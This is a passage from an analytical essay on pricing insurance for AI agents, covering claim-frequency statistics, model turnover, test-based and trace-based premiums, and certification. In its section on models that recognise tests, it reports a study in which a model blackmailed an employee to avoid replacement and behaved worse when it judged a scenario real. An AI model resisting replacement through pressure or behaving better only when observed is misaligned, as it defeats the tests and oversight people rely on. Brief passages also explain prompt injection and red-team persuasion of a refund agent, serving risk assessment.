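An insurer could begin with an easier question, which is whether open-ended agents have more claims at all. The usual statistical comparison allows a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and aims for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of policy-years needed in each class is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

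where p₁ and p₂ are the two yearly claim frequencies. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

For claim frequencies of 1% and 2%, the formula gives about 2,300 policy-years per class. The insurer would expect around 23 claims from task-bounded agents and 46 from open-ended ones. If claims were ten times rarer, at 0.1% and 0.2%, the insurer would need about 23,500 policy-years per class and would expect roughly the same number of claims.

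A specialist insurer could conceivably reach 2,300 policy-years, but the size of the discount would still be very uncertain. If one class had 23 claims and the other had 46, the 95% range for the ratio between their true claim frequencies would run from about 1.2 to 3.3, so a discount based on frequency could be anywhere from 17% to 70%. The insurer would also have a one-in-five chance of failing to detect the difference.

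Even a clear difference in claims might not be due to scope. Companies that give agents broad goals may be younger, less careful or in riskier industries than companies that use agents for refunds. The insurer would have to compare similar companies, which divides the same claims into smaller groups. Separating the effect of an agent's permissions from the effect of its goal would require still more data, on a third class of agents.

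### Models change faster than claims arrive

All these calculations assume that the claim frequency stays the same while the insurer collects data. The textbook section *17.2 Limited fluctuation credibility theory* states that the classical method assumes the average is stable over time or across the members of a class.

Stable risk is a poor assumption for agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that the cycle of developing a system, deploying it and learning from its use takes about 8 months for agents, compared with about 10 years for cars and 50 years for nuclear power plants. The length of the tasks agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months. A deployer's risk can therefore change a great deal during an annual policy.

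A model can also leave the market soon after its release. Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first restricted access to it. By July, Trout and colleagues' report described the release and later removal of models of that class. The case is unusual because the US government's national security concerns had limited wider deployment, but an insurer would have had almost no time to collect claims.

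Suppose a typical version stays in use for three months. Each policy then provides only a quarter of a policy-year of experience with that version, so the insurer needs four times as many policies in force at once.

| Aim | Policy-years per class | Policies per class in force at once, if a version serves three months |
|---|---|---|
| Tell 1% from 2% | 2,300 | 9,300 |
| Tell 0.1% from 0.2% | 23,500 | 94,000 |
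| Estimate 1% to within 5% | 108,000 | 433,000 |

All 9,300 agents in each class would have to run on the same version. This is more realistic than it sounds, because three providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. That concentration also makes simultaneous claims more likely.

### What claims from an old version are worth

Insurers faced changing risks long before AI, and actuaries have studied how quickly old claims become less useful for predicting new ones. Mahler (1990) uses baseball results as a substitute for insurance data in *An Example of Credibility and Shifting Risk Parameters*. The insureds are the sixteen major league teams from 1901 to 1960, and each team's claims experience is the percentage of games it loses. Baseball has advantages over real insurance data because no team enters or leaves, the records are complete, and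 every team plays about 150 games a year.

The teams clearly differed in quality. If they had been equally good, about 95% would have lost between 49% and 51% of their games over the sixty years, but only three of the sixteen did. Past results were therefore useful for predicting future ones, as experience rating requires.

Each team also changed over time. Results one year apart had a correlation of about 0.65 in the National League and 0.63 in the American League. For results five years apart, the correlations were about 0.31 and 0.27, and for results ten years apart, they were too weak to distinguish from chance.

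This reverses the usual advice to collect as much data as possible. When Mahler predicted a team's next season from its latest season and the league average, the best weight on the latest season was 68% in the National League. Adding older seasons with equal weight did not improve the predictions, and in the American League, using five seasons instead of one increased the average squared error by almost a fifth. It works better to give each new season a fixed weight and the previous estimate the rest. If the latest season counts for 60%, the one before counts for 24% and the one before that for about 10%.

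Delay also made the predictions less accurate. When Mahler had to use the season before last instead of the most recent one, the best weight fell from 68% to 51%, and the squared error rose by about a third. He notes that insurers face this kind of delay more often than they get last year's data in time. A liability claim involving an agent could easily take longer than three months to reach the insurer, which would then be pricing the current version with claims from an earlier one.

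Nobody knows whether agents change faster or slower than baseball teams in this sense. A new version might barely affect the refund agent's errors, or it might remove most of them and introduce others. An insurer could use weights to discount old claims, as in the baseball example, but it would have to estimate those weights from agents' own claims.

Some claims evidence should remain useful after a change of model. The refund agent's cap and queue are part of the deployment, so an enforced cap would still limit each refund to $250 under a new model. Claims from earlier versions would therefore still be a reasonable guide to the size of each mistaken payment, but a weaker guide to the number of mistakes, which depends much more on the model.

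The business agent's claims would probably go out of date sooner. Its instruction to raise profit would stay the same, but a more capable model could find new ways to follow it. An insurer might have a year of claims about misleading emails just as a new version starts to renegotiate contracts with suppliers. If so, claims experience would be least useful for the class that is hardest to price by other means. This is only a plausible guess, since there isn't enough data to test it.

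The ratio between the classes may last longer than the frequency of either. Suppose a new version halved the invented frequencies from 1% and 2% to 0.5% and 1%. Old claims would overstate both, but open-ended agents would still have twice as many claims as task-bounded ones. An insurer could compare the classes within each version and then combine the comparisons. If frequencies stayed around 1% and 2%, it would need about 2,300 policies per class for a year under each of four versions, instead of 9,300 at once. Baseball results loosely support this idea. New York's American League team had the lowest losing percentage over the sixty years, even though its results changed significantly from one period to another.

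Still, the ratio might not be constant for agents. Trout and colleagues cite research finding that AI systems' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability. Additional capability might have little effect on the refund agent's claims, because its permissions limit how it can use that capability, but it might give the business agent more ways to cause a loss. The gap between the classes would then widen with each version, and an average across versions would understate the current difference.

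### Why average cost is harder to estimate than frequency

Most of the difference in expected loss between the invented pair comes from the average cost of a claim. This average is usually harder to estimate than claim frequency because costs vary so much.

Open Actuarial Textbooks derives the full-credibility standard for average cost the same way as the one for frequency. The required number of claims is 1,082 multiplied by the square of the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of claim costs divided by their average. The insurer needs 1,082 claims, as it does for frequency, if the standard deviation equals the average, and nine times as many if the standard deviation is three times the average.

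Suppose, with invented figures, that 98% of the business agent's claims cost $100,000 and the other 2% cost $20.1 million. The average is still $500,000, but the coefficient of variation is about 5.6. Estimating the average to within 5% would take about 34,000 claims, or 1.7 million policy-years at a claim frequency of 2% a year.

An insurer could therefore easily miss the difference in severity. The ranking comparison would produce 46 open-ended claims, and there is about a 39% chance that none of them would be large. The observed average would then be $100,000, the same as for the refund agent, and the insurer would conclude that the business agent costs twice as much to cover instead of ten times as much. The observed average would be about $535,000 with one large claim and about $970,000 with two.

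Insurers can stop a single large claim from distorting a premium. Meyers, in *An Analysis of Experience Rating*, describes plans that limit how much of any one loss enters the calculation and treat the "primary" part of a loss separately from the "excess" above it. These plans make premiums more stable, but they would remove much of the evidence of how bounded and open-ended agents differ. If an insurer counted only the first $100,000 of each claim in the example, the two agents would appear to have identical severity. The insurer would have to price the excess using something else, such as judgement or tests.

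A policy limit also narrows the gap in the insurer's own costs. With a limit of $5 million per claim, the business agent's average claim would cost the insurer $198,000 instead of $500,000, and its yearly expected loss would fall from $10,000 to $3,960. The refund agent's expected loss would remain $1,000. The insurer's costs would then justify charging about four times as much for the business agent, and the deployer would bear losses above the limit. This makes pricing somewhat easier, but the premium then reflects less of the danger of open-ended agents.

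As far as Trout and colleagues are aware, public incident databases rarely or never include exact dollar figures, so insurers mostly have to rely on their own claims to estimate costs. They can also use data on similar losses that did not involve AI, such as data breaches or bad financial advice from a human. That seems reasonable for the refund agent, since shops made mistaken payments before AI. It is harder for the business agent, because the insurer would first have to guess which kinds of loss the agent might cause.

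The largest losses may also be growing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* contrasts two cases. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. In a 2025 lawsuit, a Minnesota solar company blamed false statements by Google's AI search feature for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Neither system was an open-ended agent, and two cases can't establish a trend. But if claims are getting larger, an average of past claims will underestimate future ones, even when the insurer has plenty of data.

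### Incidents and usage from 2023 to 2025

With so few insurance claims available, the nearest thing to a claim frequency for AI is a comparison of public incidents with usage. AIUC, the insurance company behind *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, built an index of each for 2023 to 2025. The incident index averages four series:

- generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports and submissions
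- lawsuits involving generative AI
- OpenAI's figures on content moderation and reports of child exploitation material
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and reports of the same material

The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, the number of ChatGPT messages, the volume of text that models process, and companies' spending on access to models. Company spending counts double to offset the weight of consumer use in the other figures.

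From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its initial level and the usage index to 19 times, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues tested whether this result depended on any one or two data series by recalculating the ratio without them. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 combinations. The exception left only the two AI companies' own figures in the incident index, and gaps in the 2023 data partly explain it.

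The report acknowledges several weaknesses in this estimate. Three yearly data points are too few to establish a trend. The incident index mixes actual harm, misuse that companies stopped and allegations in lawsuits. Usage comes mostly from consumers, while companies have reasons not to disclose failures in their own operations. The ratio also doesn't measure the absolute level of risk or the size of losses. A comparison within OpenAI shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, its moderation figures rose 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12%. Better detection may have inflated the moderation figures, so the true improvement could be larger.

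The estimate is still useful to insurers because it illustrates how claims per policy can rise even while each task becomes safer, if usage grows much faster than the number of customers. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that premiums track AI usage. They also report anecdotal evidence that a company's usage jumps when it moves from a pilot to full production. Claims from the pilot would then be a poor guide to the following year's claims, even with the same model and permissions.

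But the estimate can't separate bounded from open-ended use, because none of its series records an agent's task, permissions or end point. Most of the incidents and usage probably don't involve agents. The combined ratio could also fall because the mix of uses changed. Suppose, with invented figures, that bounded use causes 1 incident per million tasks and open-ended use causes 10. If bounded use grew from 50% to 90% of tasks, the combined rate would fall from 5.5 to 1.9 per million, although neither kind had become safer. Even if open-ended use became twice as dangerous in the meantime, the combined rate would still fall to 2.9.

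To measure the difference, insurers would need to record the agent's scope and model version for every claim and every policy without a claim. They could collect enough records sooner by pooling them in a shared database, as long as they all defined scope the same way.

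## Can inspection and testing replace loss history?

An insurer that can't wait for claims can check an agent's account settings and approval procedures, or give the agent thousands of trial tasks and count the failures. Insurers already inspect buildings, reactors and computer networks for the same reason. Inspection works well for checking an agent's permissions, and tests work well for measuring mistakes that happen often. Neither helps much in measuring a 1% or 2% yearly chance of a claim, which is what an insurer needs to do for the invented pair.

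### Inspection in older lines of insurance

In the US, the Insurance Services Office scores communities on how well they can fight fires. Its Fire Suppression Rating Schedule awards up to 105.5 points for emergency communications, the fire department's equipment and training, and the water supply. Property insurers charge less where the score is better, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The paper proposes a similar score for AI agents that would combine the state of an agent's guardrails, its monitoring, its stress test results and the deployer's governance.

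Trout and colleagues argue that insurers give fire discounts because the schedules work, and cite an estimate that updated building codes bring benefits of $11 for every $1 of cost. That estimate is a good argument for better building codes, but it doesn't measure how well a community's score predicts its claims. Fire insurers have also had a long time to compare scores with losses, while a new score for agents would have no such record. Trout and colleagues trace the fire schedule back to 1915, citing a work from that year whose title refers to insurance costs "based upon combined experience averages".

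Malpractice insurance for anaesthetists has a similar history. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for those who adopted recommended safety practices, but the insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists had worked out those practices by studying past claims.

Nuclear insurance is a closer precedent because serious accidents are rare. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* describes on-site inspections that supply information for underwriting and rating, in addition to inspections by the US nuclear regulator and an industry body. Trout and colleagues cite Gudgel (2023) for their figure of up to about a 40% difference between premiums. In *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, Gudgel uses liability and property premiums and measures of nuclear safety to show a relationship between insurance and safety. The relationship is encouraging, but it could exist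 because discounts made operators more careful, because careful operators earned discounts, or both.

The nuclear case also gives some idea of how accurate a price can be without many claims. Insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, and a later study found that this was the right order of magnitude. A government report from the same period estimated once in 20,000 reactor-years, so two groups that had both studied reactors closely disagreed by a factor of 50. For the invented pair, a fourfold error in each estimate would be enough to make the ranges overlap, so even an estimate as good as the nuclear insurers' might not settle the price difference.

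Trout and colleagues cite two academic papers from 2019 and a post by the insurer Coalition about premium credits as evidence for cyber discounts of up to 25%. The papers predate the ransomware wave of 2020 and 2021, which changed how insurers check security. Joerg Proeve, a former executive at a cyber insurance firm, writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that applicants used to claim they had multi-factor authentication when, about half the time, they had not set it up properly. An insurer that relied on those answers could give a discount for a control that didn't work. Insurers began to verify the answers independently only after ransomware losses forced them to.

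Agents are harder to check from outside than networks. Cyber insurers can scan a company's network for open ports and signs of malware without being given access. An outsider who talks to a company's chatbot may learn something about how easily it can be manipulated, but nothing about what an agent is authorized to do or what size of payment needs approval. The insurer has to ask for access to learn that, and Proeve warns that policyholders may refuse because they fear the insurer will use what it finds to dispute a claim. Insurers may also not want to look, because they could be liable if they discover a weakness and don't act on it.

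These objections matter less for the refund agent than for the business agent. An inspector could check the refund agent's cap in an afternoon and would not need to see much else. To check the business agent, the inspector would need access to the retailer's email, payments and code.

### Do cyber insurers' loss ratios prove that controls work?

US regulators publish loss ratios (claims divided by premiums) for the 20 largest cyber insurance groups, and Trout and colleagues compare the best quartile with the worst. From 2018 to 2024, the best quartile's loss ratios were consistently more than 20% below the market's. The gap between the two quartiles grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware attacks surged, and narrowed later when premiums rose. Trout and colleagues conclude that accurate pricing alone can't explain such a gap, and that careful selection of customers,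 mandatory security controls and advice on preventing losses must also have had an effect.

They may well have had an effect, but it can't be established from the loss ratios, because a loss ratio also falls when premiums rise. Two insurers with $500,000 of claims each would have loss ratios of 50% and 25% if one collected $1 million in premiums and the other $2 million, even if their customers had identical security. An insurer can also pay fewer claims by screening out companies with poor security, without making anybody safer. Such screening would still be useful for pricing agents, since an insurer only needs to know which customers are riskier, but it would not show that a control reduces losses.

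Luck also produces a gap between the best and worst quarters, because insurers are sorted into quarters by their results. Suppose 20 insurers had identical customers, prices and controls, and chance alone spread their loss ratios around an average of 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points (invented figures). The five luckiest would average about 26% and the five unluckiest about 74%, a gap of almost 50 points. A bad year for ransomware would widen the gap, since a few very large claims would fall on some insurers and miss others. Luck would be a less likely explanation if the same insurers did well year after year. Trout and colleagues do name two specialists, Corvus and Beazley, whose reported loss ratios match those of the best quarter.

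The report's other evidence is a survey of German businesses, in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years for insured companies and by 250% across the economy. The survey compares losses directly, so it avoids the problem with premiums. But companies that buy cyber insurance may already take security more seriously. The report acknowledges that scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurers improve security, partly because criminals may attack more when they expect an insurer to pay the ransom.

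### A pricing formula that uses tests

Trout and colleagues propose to use tests where claims data are missing. Written out in full, their formula is

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) / (1 − profit margin)

The table fills in the formula for the refund agent, on the assumption that it handles 100,000 refunds a year.

| Term | Where the estimate comes from | Refund agent (invented) |
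|---|---|---|
| Severity | Past incidents, similar losses without AI, adversarial tests | $100,000 per claim |
| Probability | Performance tests, and eventually claims | 1 in 10 million per refund |
| Exposure | Measured usage of the agent | 100,000 refunds a year |
| System factor | Safeguards and design | 1.0 |
| Sector factor | The deployer's industry | 1.0 |
| Accumulation factor | The chance of many claims from one cause | 1.1 |
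| Profit margin | The insurer's choice | 10% |

Multiplying the first three terms gives an expected loss of $1,000 a year. The accumulation factor raises this to $1,100, and dividing by 0.9 gives a premium of about $1,222. The formula has no term for claims handling or brokers' commissions, so an insurer would have to add them or include them in the margin.

The system factor covers features that probably affect risk but whose effect is hard to measure. One example is protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Some defences separate the agent's instructions from the data it handles, so that the data can't change what the agent does. Others try to recognise suspicious text, but a creative attacker can get past them. Trout and colleagues want insurers to charge less when an agent has the first, stronger kind. The sector factor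 allows for the greater cost of errors in some industries. A mistake in financial services, for example, may bring in regulators, which the same mistake in a shop's stock control probably wouldn't.

Performance tests estimate the probability of failure by measuring how often an agent fails under the conditions it is likely to face. For the refund agent, a tester could replay a few thousand past requests and compare the agent's decisions with the correct ones. Unlike an average of past claims across the industry, such a test measures the current version of this particular agent, with its own instructions and safeguards.

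Estimates of severity come partly from adversarial tests, or red teaming, in which testers try to make the agent do as much damage as possible. They might pose as customers and try to persuade the refund agent to pay the same claim repeatedly. Trout and colleagues recommend long conversations, because an agent that refuses a request at first may give in by the tenth attempt. The worst result is a lower bound on the largest possible loss, though the report treats it as an upper bound. If testers get $40,000 out of the agent, a better attacker might get more. Only an enforced limit, such as a payment system that stops all refunds once the day's total reaches $25,000, gives a true maximum. The business agent could send a defamatory email or delete a database, and no setting in a payment system caps the cost of either.

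Insurers also shouldn't treat the success rate of test attacks as the probability of a loss. If one attack in 20 works on the refund agent, the yearly chance of a claim still depends on how many customers attack it, which the tests can't measure.

### Insuring the tested quantity itself

Insurers can't be sure how an agent's failures in testing will translate into claims. A wrong refund may cost $20 and go unnoticed, or it may be the first of 400. Munich Re's aiSure avoids most of this problem. According to Insurance Thought Leadership, it pays if the model's accuracy drops below an agreed threshold or if the model produces discriminatory outputs. For accuracy-based payouts, measured accuracy is direct evidence of how likely a payout is.

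Suppose, with invented figures, that the retailer checks a random sample of 1,000 refund decisions each month, and the policy pays $10,000 for any month when the sample's accuracy is below 99%. If the agent's true accuracy is 99.5%, the sample will contain more than ten errors in only about 1.3% of months, and the expected payout is about $1,600 a year. If the true accuracy is 99.2%, the chance rises to about 18% a month and the expected payout to about $22,000 a year. The price is very sensitive to the agent's true accuracy, which is easy to measure. A record of 10,000 past decisions with 50 errors would put it between about 99.3% and 99.6%. That rules out 99.2%, although the insurer would still want some margin for error.

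However, the payout may not match the loss. If the refund agent made its 400 mistaken payments within one month, accuracy would fall to about 95% and the policy would pay $10,000 towards a loss of $100,000. If the same mistakes were spread over the year, accuracy would average 99.1%, and the policy would pay only in the months when the sample happened to contain enough of them. The retailer could buy a larger payout, but then it would sometimes receive money when it had lost very little.

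This type of cover also needs a measure that both sides can check. Proeve compares it with weather insurance, where a reading from an independent weather station triggers the payout. An AI system's score depends on the test set, the evaluator, the model version and the business that uses it, so the policy has to fix all of these in advance. That is feasible for an agent that makes refund decisions, but not for one told to raise profit.

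### How many clean tests are enough?

Tests for rare and expensive failures will usually find none, so the insurer has to decide how much to rely on a clean result. The mathematics is simple if the tests are independent and resemble real tasks.

1. Let p be the probability that a task fails. The probability that n tests in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
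3. When p is small, the solution is approximately −ln(0.05) / n, which is 2.996 / n, or about 3/n.

After 5,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/5,000, or 0.06%. An agent that fails at that rate would fail about 60 times in 100,000 tasks. The agent may be much safer than that, but the tests can't confirm it.

The refund agent has a 1% chance of a claim over 100,000 refunds, or about one claim per 10 million refunds. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, the insurer would need about 30 million tests without a failure. At one cent each, the tests would cost $300,000, while the premium from section 1's formula is $2,300. The insurer would also have to repeat the tests for each new version of the model.

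A clean run of 5,000 tests gives an insurer almost no evidence about which of the two agents should have the higher premium. If the business agent also carried out 100,000 tasks a year, its 2% yearly chance of a claim would mean one claim per 5 million tasks. The refund agent would then have a 99.95% chance of passing all 5,000 tests, and the business agent a 99.90% chance. Testing on this scale can identify an agent that is unfit for use, but it can't distinguish between two agents that both fail very rarely, even when one fails twice as often.

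The bound also holds only if each test provides new information. If a tester took 100 customer requests and reworded each 50 times, the agent might handle all 50 versions of a request the same way. The 5,000 tests could then provide little more information than 100 would, and the upper limit would be closer to 3% than to 0.06%.

### Getting by with fewer tests

Insurers can reduce the number of tests by concentrating on the tasks that could cause a large loss. Suppose only 1,000 of the refund agent's 100,000 yearly requests could lead to a run of repeated payments, for example because they arrive in bulk after a product recall. A 1% yearly chance of a claim would then mean one claim per 100,000 such requests, and the insurer would need about 300,000 clean tests instead of 30 million. That is still a lot, and it is enough only if the other 99,000 requests are harmless. If the agent's permissions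 only let it pay refunds up to a cap, an inspector can rule out most kinds of large loss before testing begins.

Insurers can avoid even more testing by dividing the path to a claim into steps. Suppose a $100,000 claim occurs only if the agent starts repeating a mistake and the retailer's accounting checks miss it until it has affected 400 refunds. The insurer could run 30,000 ordinary tests to show that the agent starts such a run in no more than one case in 10,000. It could then insert 3,000 false refunds into a copy of the accounts. If the checks caught them all, the upper limit for a miss would be one in 1,000. Multiplying the two limits gives one in 10 million, after 33,000 tests instead of 30 million, though with a combined confidence of at least 90% rather than 95%.

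Trout and colleagues call the deliberate insertion of faults "chaos testing", a practice that Netflix, Amazon and Google developed for their own software. They recommend it mainly for systems of several agents, to find out whether one agent's error spreads to the others. The figure of one in 10 million for the chance of a claim holds only if the agent's failures and the accounting software's failures are unrelated. A mistaken refund that resembles a normal one may get past both, so the true chance could be far higher.

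Stress tests can also reveal failures sooner. Testers could give the refund agent contradictory records, very long conversations or a flood of simultaneous requests. If failures were 1,000 times as common under these conditions, 30,000 stress tests without a failure would support the same conclusion as 30 million ordinary ones. But the insurer would need to know that ratio, which it could learn only by observing failures under ordinary conditions as well. Even without the ratio, stress tests can rank two versions of the same agent, which may justify a modest discount for the more robust one.

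All of these methods work better for task-bounded agents. For the business agent, the insurer would have to guess which of its possible actions are dangerous, and the steps that lead from an email or a code change to a large loss are different every time. An insurer that priced from tests would probably end up with a well-supported premium for the refund agent and a large uncertainty loading for the business agent. Part of that price difference would reflect how hard the business agent is to test rather than how often it causes losses.

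### Sampling a queue and sampling a goal

A tester can draw a random sample of the retailer's past refund requests, remove the customers' names and ask the agent to decide each case. Most of next month's requests will resemble last month's, so the failure rate in the sample is a fair estimate of the failure rate in use. However, customers may learn how to deceive the agent, and a new product may bring unfamiliar complaints. The retailer can deal with both by taking a fresh sample every few months.

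No comparable record exists for the business agent, because it chooses its tasks as it goes. A tester could write 5,000 business problems, but the agent might spend its time on something the tester hadn't thought of, such as renegotiating a lease. The results of its actions also depend on how suppliers, customers and competitors respond, and a tester would have to invent those responses in a simulation. Tests might also have to run much longer, because a plan to raise profit may take months to go wrong, whereas a refund takes minutes.

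Open-ended agents are also harder to score. Two trained reviewers would usually agree on whether a customer was entitled to a refund, but they might disagree on whether an aggressive email to a supplier was good negotiation or likely to provoke a lawsuit.

Test results for one use also don't transfer to another. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares an agent that trades for a brokerage with one that summarises documents inside a law firm. They might share a model, guardrails and a safety certificate, and still differ enormously in how likely they are to cause a claim and how much it would cost. If a retailer built both invented agents on one model, a good score for that model would be relevant to both premiums but couldn't explain a difference between them.

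### Models that recognise a test

The 3/n bound assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests and in use. Some models can distinguish the two, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) describes such models as increasingly common. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) put models in fictional companies where they could blackmail an employee to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 did so far more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was being tested. The comparison relies on what the model wrote about its situation, which may not be what determined its behaviour, and the scenario was deliberately extreme.

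An agent that behaves better when it recognises a test is a worse problem for an insurer than a shortage of tests. Suppose it fails once in a million tasks when it recognises a test and once in 10,000 when it does not. Thirty million recognised tests would produce about 30 failures, giving a precise estimate of the failure rate that was 100 times too low. More tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

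A model's ability to recognise a test matters more for some failures than for others. If the refund agent misreads a date on a receipt, it would probably make the same mistake in a test. Recognition is a greater concern for behaviour that a model might avoid when it appears to be under observation, such as deceiving a customer to increase profit. The business agent has more opportunities than the refund agent to behave this way.

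Refund tests are also easier to disguise. The retailer could put copies of real requests into the agent's normal queue and block the resulting payments downstream, so the agent would see nothing unusual. To test the business agent safely, somebody would have to build a fake company with fake suppliers and bank accounts, and a capable model would have many chances to notice that it was being tested.

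### Gallagher Re's objection

*Anthropic's Fourth Way*, a June 2026 report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, describes current AI evaluation methods as "not designed for underwriting" and unfit for that purpose, in a passage that Proeve quotes. Most evaluations are benchmarks, which score a model's capability on fixed tasks. According to Global Reinsurance, they are useful for comparing models under controlled conditions but don't fully capture how a model behaves outside them. *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods* (Mixides, 2026) similarly summarises the complaint as too much attention to measured performance and too little to behaviour in real operations.

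The "fourth way" in the title is Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model to a vetted group of partners. *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) explains that Gallagher Re treats this as a new category alongside open-source, open-weight and fully proprietary models. Ed Pocock, Gallagher Re's head of cyber security, argues that nobody can meaningfully price a model that independent evaluators can't examine. In *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Insurance Business), he adds that insurers might charge for the uncertainty, which would raise costs for everyone.

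The criticism of benchmarks is fair, and Trout and colleagues largely agree with it. They call benchmarks "blunt instruments" that help an insurer sort applications and follow trends but are less useful for pricing a specific deployment. Their proposal relies on performance tests of the deployed agent, so Gallagher Re's objection applies less to it. Replaying the retailer's own refund requests, for example, measures operational behaviour fairly directly.

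Restricted access is also less of an obstacle when the insurer wants to test an agent rather than the model behind it. A deployer with access to a restricted model could let the insurer send requests to its refund agent. The insurer would not learn how the model behaves in general, which it doesn't need to know for an agent that can do only one thing but does need to know for the business agent.

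Proeve says an insurer needs a measurement that correlates with how often losses happen, corresponds to their expected cost and works across a whole portfolio of customers, and he has not seen anyone publicly demonstrate one. Demonstrating one would require claims data. Armilla has evaluated more than 500 AI systems, according to his article. If all of them were insured and had the refund agent's invented 1% chance of a claim, they would produce about five claims a year, far too few to tell whether the systems with better scores had fewer losses. Tests can therefore give an insurer a starting price, but only loss history can confirm that test scores predict losses.

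An insurer could partly check test scores against smaller failures, which are much more common. If the refund agents with the best scores also made the fewest wrong payments in their first months of use, the insurer would have evidence that the scores predict ordinary errors. It would still have to assume that agents that make fewer ordinary errors also cause fewer $100,000 claims.

### AIUC's certificate, and who should do the testing

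AIUC certifies a customer's system against its own standard, AIUC-1, before offering cover. To earn the certificate, a system has to reach set scores in standardised tests, which AIUC requires every quarter. The standard also prescribes specific safeguards, such as filters that check outputs against source material and citations that users can see, both to address invented answers. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, so it can keep up with new models better than standards that take years to change.

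Proeve reports that certification involves thousands of adversarial simulations. Even if a system passed 5,000 of them without a failure, the 0.06% upper limit on its failure rate would apply only to attacks like those AIUC tried, not to ordinary tasks or new attacks. An underwriter therefore learns more from how the testers chose the simulations and how many the system failed than from how many they ran.

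A certificate also shows only whether an agent passed, so if the refund agent and the business agent both pass, an insurer can't use it to price them differently. The scores behind the certificate would tell an insurer more, and Trout and colleagues expect underwriters to use them. The standard doesn't cover the companies that supply the underlying models, so a certified agent could still fail because of a fault in its model.

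Proeve's main criticism is that the evaluator is also the insurer, so its data can't be independent. AIUC earns money when it sells policies, which gives it a reason to pass customers who ought to fail. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* discloses AIUC's interest in its comparison of four standards and describes attempts to limit the conflict, such as applying the same criteria to all four.

An insurer that certifies a dangerous agent has to pay the resulting claims. Trout and colleagues point out that companies which only sell assurance have little money at stake in the risks they assess. An auditor that passes a dangerous agent may lose some of its reputation, but its fee is the same whatever happens. In principle, this makes insurers more careful examiners than auditors.

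This is a good argument, but it applies less clearly to AIUC than to a conventional insurer. Proeve lists AIUC among the Lloyd's coverholders, firms that sell policies on behalf of insurers, and reports that Beazley insures the policies AIUC sells. If so, Beazley pays the claims, and a bad certificate would hurt AIUC mainly if its income depended on claims or if Beazley ended the arrangement. Claims may also take years to arrive, and a careless certifier could sell many more policies in the meantime. AIUC would have a stronger incentive to certify carefully if it had to pay a fixed share of every claim.

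Insurers faced a similar choice with electrical equipment. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories, a separate organisation that wrote safety standards and tested products. It no longer depends on insurers for funding. Proeve proposes a comparable independent body for AI, which would stand between the insurer and the deployer as a credit rating agency stands between lender and borrower. This body would not sell policies, but if deployers paid for its tests, it would have an incentive to give them good scores.

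## Does pricing from activity logs work only for bounded agents?

Inspections and tests happen mostly before an agent starts work. After that, an insurer with access to the agent's traces could base its price on what the agent does. Xu and colleagues propose a way to do this and argue that it works only for agents with a defined role. Their mathematics doesn't prove that, and they tested their prices against losses calculated by rule. Still, they have a good practical reason for the restriction, since past traces help set next year's premium only if next year's work will be similar.

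### From a log to an expected loss

The insured unit is an "episode", which combines a customer, a task and the trace the agent leaves. Xu and colleagues chose this unit because the same tool call can be harmless for one customer and ruinous for another. In their model, customers who only look things up have an average of $2,000 in assets at stake, while those running financial operations have $250,000.

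Software first sorts every action in a trace into a type, such as reading, writing, messaging, paying or deleting. Fixed rules then give the action five scores:

- Irreversibility is how hard the action is to undo. Reading a file scores 0, sending an email 0.8, a completed payment 0.9 and a permanent deletion 1.
- Blast radius is how many files, records or outside parties the action affects.
- Uncertainty is how likely the agent would be to choose something else if it faced the same step again.
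- Timing is how far through the task the action comes.
- Attribution is how clearly the log would show that the agent caused a loss.

The rules multiply irreversibility by a weighted sum of the other four scores, so an action that changes nothing scores zero, however uncertain it is. In the simulations, removing irreversibility lowers the correlation between the estimated and true risk rankings from 0.948 to 0.751, while removing any other score changes it by less than 0.01.

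The score for a whole trace is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average score among the riskiest fifth of actions. An S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers converts the trace score into a probability of failure. The expected loss is that probability multiplied by the likely cost after the deductible and policy limit, with a discount if the agent's responsibility would be hard to prove. The premium is the expected loss plus a margin and a share of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, as in the formula from section 1.

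In one worked example, a coding agent repairs software and then updates a live customer database. Eight of its ten actions only read files or run checks, and these score zero. Editing the software scores 0.08 and updating the database scores 0.62. The method estimates a 22% chance of failure with $29,200 at stake, which gives an expected loss of $6,453. The average loss in the worst 5% of cases is about $18,300, and the premium is $12,324.

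That result depends heavily on small choices in the rules. The example counts only the riskiest action as the tail, although a fifth of its ten actions is two. Averaging the two riskiest would cut the estimated chance of failure to about 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800.

### What the scores miss

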